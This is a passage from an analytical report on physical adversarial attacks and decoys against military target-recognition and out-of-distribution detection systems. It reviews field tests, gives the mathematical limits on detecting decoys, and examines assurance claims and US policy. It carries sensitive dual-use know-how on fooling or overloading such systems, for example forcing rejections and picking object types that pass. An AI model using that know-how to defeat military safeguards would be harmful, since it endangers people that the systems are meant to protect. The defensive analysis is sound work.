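| RAND and Georgetown, 2022 | Drone, mostly at about 120 m | No frame in which a patch worked | None |
| Incheon, 2026, pattern on the roof | Building, about 40 m | Average score fell to between 20% and 34% of normal | None |
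| Incheon, 2026, pattern around the car | Building, about 40 m | Average score fell to 43% and 75% of normal | None |
| Incheon, 2026, pattern on the roof | Drone, about 60 m | Average score fell to between 21% and 75% of normal | None |
| Bangkok region and Canberra, 2026 | Scale models, equivalent to 21–49 m, almost straight down | 0 successes in 21 | None |

For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed printed patches to the roof of a Jeep, laid others on the ground in the Californian desert and filmed 22 drone sequences. The patches matter for joint failure because, when inserted digitally, they made the object-detection network report many objects that were not there. They also reduced average precision, a measure of how well the network finds and labels objects, from 0.45 to 0.00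 on one collection of aerial car images.

None of this carried over to the drone footage. The false objects did appear when the researchers photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, so the prints were usable. In one digital example, shrinking the patch or the background to 89.5% of its size removed the effect. The printed patches were also only about 1/40 as long and as wide as the area they would have covered in the satellite images used to design some of them.

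Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real threat from such patterns may be overstated. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they designed only one of their eight patches to work at a range of sizes, and they report that this did not help. An opponent who matched the patch to the altitude and camera might do better.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used adversarial patterns to lower an object detector's scores for real cars. They knew the detector's weights, varied size and angle while searching for a pattern, and filmed three cars in sun and shade. In the best case, a roof pattern cut the average score for a car in the shade at 40 metres to about a fifth of its normal value. Another patterned car, in sunlight at 60 metres, kept 75% of its normal score.

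These ratios measure how far the score falls, not how often the car is hidden. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 may leave the car above the threshold for reporting it, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.4, which is the same ratio, may hide it. In digital tests, strips around the car lowered its score by 85.5% and a roof pattern lowered it by 72.6%, but the roof pattern worked better outdoors. Patterns optimized with simulated rain, snow and fog lowered the scores less than patterns optimized without them, even in tests with simulated weather.

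Shrestha and colleagues photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without printed patterns. None of the 21 usable pairs of photographs counted as a success. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of 21 failures would be $(1-p)^{21}$, which drops to 5% at $p = 0.133$. The test therefore rules out rates above 13.3% with 95% confidence under these conditions, but not the 12.1% rate from their simulation of almost overhead views. They estimate that distinguishing 12.1% from zero would take about 100 pairs.

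Their simulations covered a wider range of views. Against one network that outlines vehicles, success fell with both altitude and angle:

| Altitude, almost overhead | Success | Angle from straight down | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% | 0–10° | 28.9% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% | 20–30° | 17.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% | 40–50° | 4.0% |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% | 60–70° | 0% |

Shrestha and colleagues also measured the effect of covering the same part of the vehicle with an ordinary object of the same size. Against object detectors, this covering alone accounted for between half and nine tenths of the pattern's apparent success. One network missed 5.3% of vehicles with the computed pattern and 4.9% with the ordinary object. Without such a comparison, a researcher could mistake the effect of covering part of the vehicle for an adversarial effect.

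### Infrared and radar

An infrared camera records heat and does not directly detect printed colour, so an attack has to change the heat it records. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), which presents a single attack meant to work on many targets, notes that early experiments used powered heat sources, while later ones used passive materials. Powered sources are hard to leave in place because they need a power supply and careful control.

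Much of the physical work on thermal images aims to hide people. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes earlier attacks that used boards, clothing and small patches, including clothing that works from several angles. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) attacks object detectors that combine a colour image with a thermal one, and it reports success against several ways of combining them. Some earlier methods worked only within 30 degrees of straight ahead and between 3 and 6 metres. This paper's analysis covers every viewing direction at distances from 2.5 to 20 metres, though even 20 metres is short for a military sensor.

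Adding infrared images to visible ones is not a sure defence against printed patterns. A pattern's colours also affect how warm its surface appears, so one print can act in both bands. *CDUPatch* (2025) reports that a patterned car stayed below a confidence of 0.5 in both visible and infrared images as the viewing angle changed. *MEC-Patch* (2026) pursues a similar attack on vehicles, using data that include 28,439 matched pairs of visible and infrared drone images.

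An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) claims the first practical near-infrared attack that works both with and without a chosen label. Near-infrared light is just beyond what people can see and is different from the heat that a thermal camera records. Existing defences failed against the attack, but a detection scheme built specifically to stop it reached an F1 score of up to 99%, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. An attack designed around this scheme might still succeed, as happened with the tampering detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke.

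Synthetic aperture radar forms an image by combining echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated reflectors placed on and around a tank. Four reflectors caused a radar classifier called AConvNet to make an error in 69.1% of cases when the attacker knew the network but not the radar's viewing direction. According to the paper, nobody has yet physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on such a radar system. The 69.1% rate is for misclassifying a familiar target, not for passing off a novel object as one.

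Human review is also a weaker safeguard for radar images than for photographs. A person can see that a photograph shows a tractor with a strange print on it, but Lemeire and colleagues point out that radar images are hard for people to interpret. An attacker may therefore have less need to make the change look innocent.

### The missing test of the out-of-distribution detector

None of the overhead tests in the table had an OOD detector running, and Lemeire and colleagues attacked only radar classifiers. The infrared work on people and vehicles measured whether an object detector still found them. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) finds that research on patch defences concentrates on colour images, with little work on infrared. The 2018 drive past traffic signs is still the closest thing to a physical test of joint failure, and its only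 safeguard against novel objects was a confidence threshold.

Most of the field tests also hide a real vehicle instead of creating a false target, so they don't test for joint failure. If the object finder misses the vehicle, the system never crops it from the scene or passes it to the OOD detector, so even a perfect OOD detector would not help. For joint failure, the object finder must detect the altered tractor in the same view that fools the classifier and the OOD detector.

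A pattern that does all of this over many views may be much harder to find than one that only hides a car. Shrestha and colleagues' results show how much strength a pattern can lose when it has to work everywhere, and each extra component adds another requirement. But the OOD detector can add little difficulty if it uses the classifier's own confidence as its score, because the blank discs on the road received an average confidence of 0.95 in successful frames. A detector that uses feature distances or another sensor might reject them. Without field tests, there is little evidence for either a high or a low estimate of the difficulty.

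### The limit that a decoy sets

For a decoy, part of the answer comes from mathematics and needs no field test. Let $P$ describe the sensor data that real targets produce and $Q$ the data that decoys produce. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of possible images:

$$d = \max_A \,|P(A) - Q(A)|$$

It is 0 if targets and decoys produce the same data and 1 if no image could come from both. An OOD detector accepts some set of images, $A$. It accepts real targets at the rate $P(A)$ and decoys at the rate $Q(A)$, and these rates can't differ by more than $d$. Therefore

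$$Q(A) \ge P(A) - d$$

With $d = 0.2$ and a threshold that accepts 95% of targets, at least 75% of decoys pass. No score or network can lower that minimum while the sensor and decoys stay the same.

Suppose a detector must accept 95 of 100 images of real rocket launchers, and is also shown 100 images of decoys. Eighty images in each group are indistinguishable from those in the other group. The other 20 launchers show something that only launchers have, and the other 20 decoys have a visible flaw. The best detector accepts the 20 unmistakable launchers, but to reach 95 it must also accept 75 of the 80 ambiguous ones, and therefore about 75 of the 80 decoys that look the same.

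The same example gives the limit on AUROC. A pair of one launcher and one decoy is undecidable only if both images come from the ambiguous groups, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The detector gets half of those pairs right by luck and at best all of the others, so AUROC can't exceed 1 − 0.32, or 0.68. In general,

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-d)^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + d - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

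The limit also applies when the detector and classifier fail together. Let $A$ be the set of images that the detector accepts and the classifier labels "launcher" with a probability of at least 0.9. If 90% of real launchers produce such images and $d$ is 0.2, at least 70% of decoys do too. Adding a second classifier to check the first does not help, because any combination of networks still uses the same sensor data.

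If a decoy is perfect, $d$ is 0, so a detector that accepts 95% of targets also accepts 95% of decoys, and its AUROC is 0.5. The object is novel, but its image is like those in the training data, which an OOD detector is meant to accept. The outcome still meets the definition of joint failure, even without a perturbation, but the detector has not malfunctioned and a better one would not help.

A printed pattern is different because anyone can tell a patterned tractor from a tank in a good photograph. The value of $d$ is then close to 1, so the limit allows a detector to reject nearly every such tractor, and a detector that accepts them is flawed.

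Engineers can sometimes find out which case they face by training a separate network on labelled images of decoys and real launchers. Suppose the original OOD detector accepts 75% of a new kind of decoy, while the separate network, tested on fresh images, accepts 95% of launchers and only 15% of decoys. Then $d$ must be at least 0.80, apart from sampling error, and the original detector was not using information that the sensor had recorded. If the separate network can't tell decoys from launchers either, the result is less conclusive, because the decoys may be very good or the network may be poor.

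Distance tends to help decoys and hurt computed patterns. A more distant sensor captures less detail, and losing detail can never increase $d$, because anyone with the sharper image could blur it and get the same data. Flaws in a decoy therefore become harder to see at long range. A computed pattern depends on detail reaching the camera, which is one reason success fell so steeply with altitude in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation. A decoy may therefore be the safer choice against a distant sensor.

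### Decoys in recent wars

The best-known recent decoys appear to have deceived people. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had deployed wooden replicas of American HIMARS rocket launchers. Russian drones spotted them, and Ukrainian officials said the replicas drew at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukraine benefits from this account, which describes no recognition software. The account is evidence that a replica can look real through a drone's camera, and that the replicas probably convinced the people who chose the targets.

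The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was then using to attack Ukraine, and that defenders had trouble telling them from armed ones. A decoy succeeds if it draws fire away from the armed drones. Here too, the public reports concern air-defence crews and their sensors, not a neural network with an OOD detector.

Claims that software was deceived are rarer and less well supported. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of United States Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Satellite images had shown tyres on Russian bombers the year before. She gave no test figures. Her example also involves a real target that becomes harder to recognise, which resembles an inlier attack more than a decoy.

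These cases show that armies build decoys in quantity and that opponents sometimes fire at them. They don't show how often software accepts a decoy as real, because the public reports omit how many decoys the software processed and how it scored them. A replica that fools people through a camera would probably fool a network trained on similar images, but a crude shape that no analyst would mistake for a launcher might also fool the network.

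### Making the difference larger

The limit depends on the data, so a defender can raise $d$ by collecting more. Adding a sensor can't reduce $d$, since the defender could always ignore the extra data. A wooden launcher may look right to a camera but have the wrong temperature. It may also never move, leave no tracks, or stand where no crew would put it.

How much another sensor adds depends on whether its evidence is independent. Suppose $d$ is 0.2 for a camera and 0.5 for an infrared imager. Together they give at least 0.5. If the two sensors' readings are independent for any given type of object, together they give at most

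$$1 - (1-0.2)(1-0.5) = 0.6$$

With $d = 0.6$ the lower limit on accepted decoys falls from 75% to 35%.

Repeated looks follow the same rule. If each look has an independent 20% chance of showing a flaw, five looks can raise $d$ to $1 - 0.8^5$, or 0.67. But if 80% of the decoys have no flaw that this sensor can record, more looks cannot raise $d$ above 0.2. Waiting for an object to move is more useful because it produces a different kind of evidence, but a real launcher may also stand still for hours.

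A second sensor helps only if the network uses its data, and training on that data does not guarantee that the network will notice when the two sensors disagree. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* reports that object detectors using both colour and thermal images still missed people in patterned clothing. Both images still showed a person, so the failure came from the networks and not from a lack of information. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that a car's radar or laser scanner might contradict a false sign, but they did not test this.

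The opponent can respond by making the decoy more realistic, but a heated decoy needs power and upkeep, and a moving one needs an engine or a tow. The invented figures below assume a detector that performs as well as the limit allows and accepts 95% of real targets.

| Situation | $d$ | Decoys accepted, at least | Highest possible AUROC | Cost of one decoy | Cost per accepted decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
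| Camera only | 0.2 | 75% | 0.68 | $10,000 | $13,300 |
| Infrared added | 0.6 | 35% | 0.92 | $10,000 | $28,600 |
| Opponent adds heat | 0.3 | 65% | 0.76 | $15,000 | $23,100 |

In the last row, 65% of decoys still pass, but the second sensor has raised the opponent's cost per success by about three quarters. Whether that increase is enough depends on what the defender spends on the sensor and on each mistaken shot. If the missile costs a million dollars, the opponent can afford a much better decoy.

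Hartnett and colleagues apply a similar cost test to printed patterns. Cheap ways to create false targets and hide real ones already exist, so a computed pattern is worth using only if it works better than a picture of another object or a plain covering. An opponent who can build a convincing wooden decoy of a launcher has little reason to depend on a pattern that may stop working when the drone flies 30 metres higher.

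## Whether detector results support a claim about contested environments

Tests of an OOD detector produce figures such as AUROC or the share of novel images accepted. A military buyer wants to know whether an operator can trust the label "tank" in a contested environment, where an opponent deliberately shapes what the sensor sees. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system will behave as claimed where it is used. A developer might offer this argument for it:

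1. The detector rejects novel objects at a measured rate.
2. The novel objects met in use resemble those in the test.
3. The opponent stays within the tested threat model.
4. Rejecting an object leads to a safe action.
5. An operator can therefore rely on a label if the detector accepts the object and the classifier is confident.

### What a measured rejection rate shows

If a detector rejects all 300 pictures of novel vehicles in a test, and the pictures are independent, its true acceptance rate for such pictures could still be as high as 1%. A detector with that rate would reject all 300 about 5% of the time. If the pictures show only ten vehicles, and the detector tends to treat all pictures of one vehicle alike, the test is closer to ten trials, and the upper limit rises to 26%. Radar collections such as MSTAR contain few vehicle types, so even a test with many images may cover few distinct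 objects.

A rate measured under attack has a further weakness, because a better attack may lower it, as happened with ATOM.

The developer can answer much of this with better testing. Outsiders who know the defence can attack the whole system at the threshold it will use, on many separate vehicles. They can count how often the detector and classifier fail together, since multiplying their separate error rates is unreliable. A certificate goes further because it doesn't depend on any particular attack, at least for the images tested.

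### Objects that the opponent chooses

Even a correct rejection rate is an average over the test objects, and an opponent doesn't have to choose objects at random. Suppose the detector accepts 5% of unaltered civilian vehicle types. An opponent with a copy of the system can try different types and use only one that passes. If types pass independently of each other, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With 60 types it is 95%. The detector would then accept nearly every object the opponent sends, even though it accepts only 5% of types.

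Even without an adversary, the conditions where a detector is used may not resemble those where it was tested. ATD separated familiar from novel images well when they came from different datasets, but did no better than chance when both came from CIFAR-10.

The developer can reply by limiting the claim to listed types of vehicle in a listed region and continuously monitoring for other types during use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review of ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but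 the developers of those three projects cannot yet reply this way.

### Whether field attackers could carry out these attacks

Researchers disagree most about the threat model premise, which concerns what real opponents can do. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found many attacks infeasible to design and deploy because they required too much knowledge of the target system and the attacker often had no practical way to deliver them. Older ways of hiding equipment can also be cheaper than adversarial attacks. The failed drone tests with printed patches, which Hartnett led, also suggest that such attacks are hard to carry out in practice.

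The RAND study examined attacks that hide objects, so it does not directly cover joint failure. Creating a false target may be harder because the object has to get past more components, but the opponent can choose which object to start with.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise finds that academic work on adversarial attacks often ignores operational conditions, and that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical if the attacker already has access. For example, an intruder who can lower the detector's threshold from 6 to 0 can defeat it without PGD. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

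In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) takes the threat more seriously, listing the military among the five areas that such attacks most immediately affect. He argues that militaries are attractive targets and are giving AI more critical tasks. That is a reason to expect attempts, but it does not show that they would succeed.

Transfer attacks provide better evidence. The patterned signs from the road test also fooled a second network, but both networks were trained on the same collection of signs, and an opponent would rarely have a military developer's training data.

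An opponent could get a copy of the network from captured equipment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly find and strike targets where jamming blocks radio control. Ukraine's military intelligence agency has published a list of the V2U's components, including a commercial computing module. Encryption or anti-tamper hardware may prevent an opponent from extracting the network from a recovered processor. But a weapon that chooses targets without a radio link has to carry its network on board, so each one that lands intact gives the opponent a chance to extract it.

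An opponent could also learn by trial and error, since a decoy that draws a missile has evidently worked. This is slow, because the opponent would need to put out about 60 decoys of each design to reliably tell one that works 30% of the time from one that works 10% of the time. The same comparison takes minutes on a captured copy.

The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. RAND's objection about attacker knowledge is strongest when a system is new and no opponent has seen it, and it weakens once an opponent has recovered a working unit. A claim that assumes the attacker has no access should lapse at that point, unless the developer has also tested against an attacker with full access.

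### When rejection helps the opponent

The developer assumes that rejection is the safe outcome. That is usually true when the system rejects a civilian tractor, because nobody then fires at it, but an air-defence system that rejects an incoming missile as "unknown" could cause a disaster.

An opponent can also cause rejections on purpose. In the earlier examples, the three familiar vehicles scored 9.0, 7.5 and 6.0, and the two novel ones scored 6.8 and 4.0. With a threshold of 6.0, the detector accepts all three familiar vehicles. An inlier attack that lowers their scores by 2 leaves them at 7.0, 5.5 and 4.0, so the detector accepts only one. If the crew lowers the threshold to 4.0 so that the detector accepts all three again, it also accepts both novel vehicles, and the opponent has got a tractor accepted without altering it.

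The opponent can also overload the crew without an inlier attack. Suppose an operator can review 20 rejected objects an hour and normally receives 12. If the opponent scatters enough strange objects to add 30 rejections an hour, the backlog grows by 22 objects an hour. The detector correctly rejects the strange objects, so a more robust detector would not help.

Research on alarms suggests how operators might respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of them matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms. The rest mostly answered all the alarms or none.

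Suppose operators treated rejections the same way. Normally, 95 of every 100 rejected objects are novel. An inlier attack then adds 60 real targets to the rejected group, so only 95 of 160, or 59%, are novel. Operators who heeded 59% of rejections and could not tell novel objects from real targets would override about 39 of the 95 correct rejections, compared with about 5 before the attack.

Professionals do not always behave like this. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding to them more slowly. Controllers often acted before the warning came.

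The difference may come from what people can check for themselves. Air traffic controllers can compare a warning with their own display of the aircraft. An operator who sees only the classifier's input image has less information to check a warning against, especially with radar. Neither study involved target recognition or an opponent who deliberately caused false alarms, so the size of the effect in a weapon system is uncertain.

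The developer can reduce the problem by treating a surge in rejections as a warning. If rejections arrive independently at an average of 12 an hour, more than 25 in one hour would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 hours. Real traffic comes in convoys, which would cluster the rejections, so the limit would have to come from field data. An opponent could still stay below it by increasing rejections slowly. Requiring a second person's approval to change the threshold would make it harder for a frustrated crew to loosen it, as the opponent intends.

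Jamming limits the choice further, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot refer a rejected object to an operator. It can only decide alone or break off the attack, and a forced rejection then protects the real target.

### From an accepted label to reliance

Even if the first four premises hold, the conclusion needs one more number, the share of accepted labels that are correct. Let $\pi$ be the share of real targets among the objects the sensor sees, and $t$ the share of those targets that the system accepts and labels correctly. Let $a$ be the share of novel objects that cause a joint failure. If operators need a share $v$ of the labels to be correct, then

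$$a \le \frac{t\,\pi\,(1-v)}{v\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table gives the highest tolerable joint-failure rate when $t$ is 0.95.

| Real targets among all objects | 90% of labels correct | 99% of labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Most published results are far above these limits. ROSS and ALOE each accepted more than half of the altered novel images in their CIFAR-10 tests, although some of those images may have received uncertain labels. ALOE's rate of 0.7% on traffic signs at 1/255 would meet three of the six limits, but those signs were easy to distinguish from the novel images.

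The opponent also influences $\pi$. If 10 of 20 objects are tanks, the top row applies. If the opponent then adds 80 decoys, only 10 of 100 objects are tanks, and the tolerable failure rate drops by about nine tenths.

Whether an operator should rely on a label depends on how they will use it. A label that is right half the time may be good enough for pointing a second sensor at the object, but not for firing. A second source of evidence also matters because the operator may have little time. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft after classifying it as an anti-radar missile, killing both crew members. No opponent had deceived the system, and the British accident summary found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

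That time may shrink. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without public disclosure. In the doctrine, the Pentagon envisions systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, and expects AI to shorten the time from detection to firing. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

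### Which premises each kind of detector supports

| Premise | Ordinary detector | Adversarially trained detector | Certified detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rejection rate | Supported for unaltered objects only | Supported for altered objects too, as far as the test attack was strong | Proven limit for each tested image |
| Resemblance to the tested objects | No support | Little support, since results depend on the training outliers | No support |
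| Opponent within the threat model | No support | Some tolerance of errors in the assumed budget | No assumption needed about knowledge or effort, but the budget still applies |
| Safe action on rejection | No support | Fewer forced rejections if training included altered familiar images | No support from GOOD or ProoD, which limit only how high a novel object can score |

Adversarial training is the only one of the three that directly addresses forced rejections, and some versions, such as ATOM, do not.

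Certification supports a claim about contested environments most strongly on the question of attacker knowledge. ProoD's upper bound on confidence holds even if the attacker has a complete copy of the system, so for input changes within the budget, it doesn't matter whether the attacker could capture the equipment. At the usual threshold, however, the bound rules out almost no attacks.

None of the three ensures that the opponent will choose objects like those in the test. Supporting that assumption requires intelligence about the opponent, wider test collections and monitoring. A perfect decoy defeats it completely, and then only more sensor data can help.

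### Directive 3000.09 and adaptive adversaries

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on this subject. It requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version required measures that would "ensure" this, and mentioned adaptive adversaries but not their countermeasures. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure".

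The new verb also suits testing better, since no test can ensure that every attack will fail. The added words about countermeasures are harder to apply. A programme manager who accepts RAND's conclusion might judge computed perturbations impracticable and leave them out of the tests, while one who expects the opponent to capture a unit would include them. The directive does not settle which manager is right, although it separately requires AI in these weapons to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing".

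Several other provisions bear on the developer's argument:

- The definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys and spoofing, so a decoy that fools a properly working detector still counts.
- Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission. It does not mean never engaging, so a detector that rejects almost everything would not satisfy the directive.
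- If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the commander's limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.
- Officials must arrange monitoring for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more tests.
- An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

The directive sets no numerical limit on errors. It leaves the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to a senior research official.

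The directive's coverage also has gaps. A weapon that attacks only targets selected by an operator must meet the testing requirement but needs no senior review. Unarmed platforms are excluded, so recognition software on a surveillance drone appears to fall outside the directive, even if the software's labels guide a strike by another weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires notice of any such waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

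The wording above is from the directive's 2023 text, which may be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the memorandum to June 5, which put the deadline at September 3. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, and it could have done so without an announcement, as with the targeting doctrine.

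The same memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This definition requires more than the developer's argument supports, since that argument covers only objects and attacks like those in the test. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, or by early October, but those methods may stay classified.

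The number of systems that need such tests may grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a planned command for drones and other unmanned weapons is due to begin operating by October 2027.

### NIST, DARPA and rules elsewhere

The directive does not define the types of attack, but a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) is one edition of that taxonomy, which NIST replaced with a revised edition in 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning they affect. Perturbing an input to a trained network is an evasion attack.

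Two of the attacker goals in NIST's taxonomy match the two ways of attacking a detector. Getting a tractor labelled as a tank is an integrity violation, because the system produces the output the attacker wants. Forcing so many rejections that the crew can't use the system is closer to an availability breakdown. A developer who reports only integrity results has therefore left out an attack that the taxonomy covers. For evasion, the taxonomy lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences that have held up best, and it warns that they reduce accuracy or need more computation. It is guidance and sets no pass mark for a weapon.

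The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded more direct work through its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which began in 2019 and produced public tools for running attacks and comparing defences. GARD also produced APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. Each patch was meant to make an object detector report a particular object that was not there, so APRICOT is one of the few physical tests of false targets.

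*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) reports that patches could make a network detect a chosen object that was not there, sometimes even when the patches had been designed for a different network. Anomaly detectors could flag many of the patches, but the researchers had not designed the patches to evade them, so this result does not show how well such a defence would work against an adaptive attack. The photographs were taken at ground level with ordinary cameras, and so differ greatly from a drone's view of a vehicle.

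GARD focused on defences and ways to evaluate them. DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), announced in 2025, is meant to build a team that attacks complete military systems. Its planned methods combine physical changes, adversarial inputs, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. Such attacks would test the premise about the threat model far more directly than an image benchmark can. The announcement contains no results.

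The European Union's AI Act is unusually explicit in requiring high-risk systems to have measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. But the act excludes systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, so a European military target-recognition system need not comply. International talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a substitute. As Just Security notes, governments still disagree about how to define such weapons, so common rules for testing their components are probably a long way off.

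### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Suppose a developer makes this claim:

> The detector makes target recognition robust to adversarial attack in contested environments.

It names no object, sensor, attack or consequence, so no test could confirm it.

Suppose the developer has run a good test, with invented results as follows. A drone photographed 200 civilian vehicles of eight types, none of them used in training. Attackers with full access to the software altered each stored image by up to 4 brightness levels per pixel to fool the detector and classifier together. Six of the vehicles passed the detector and received a target label with at least 90% probability. The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

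The attackers also altered pictures of 150 real targets to get them rejected. The detector rejected 52 of them, compared with 12 when the pictures were unaltered. The evidence would support this claim:

> This claim applies to the tested camera, in daylight, at heights of 60 to 120 metres, and to the eight listed types of civilian vehicle. An attacker with full access to the software altered stored images by up to 4 brightness levels per pixel, and the system then gave a confident target label to 6 of 200 vehicles. For similar vehicles, we estimate a rate below 6% under the same attack. A stronger attack could succeed more often. The same attacker caused the system to reject 52 of 150 real targets. Rejected objects go to an operator, who is not allowed to authorise an attack on them unless a second sensor identifies them. If rejections exceed the tested hourly limit, the system stops giving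 labels and reports possible interference. An accepted label justifies pointing a second sensor at the object, but not firing at it. We have not tested printed patterns, decoys, other vehicle types, night-time images or larger pixel changes.

The restriction on firing follows from the numbers. The system accepted 138 of the 150 unaltered targets, or 92%. This calculation assumes that it labelled all of those correctly, that every novel vehicle is altered, and that 6% of the novel vehicles cause a joint failure. If half of all objects are real targets, about 94% of the labels that reach the operator are correct. If only one in ten is a real target, the figure falls to 63%, and the other 37% of labels are on civilian vehicles.

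The test assumed full access, so losing a drone to the opponent would not by itself invalidate the claim, but a new camera, a retrained network or a ninth type of vehicle would.
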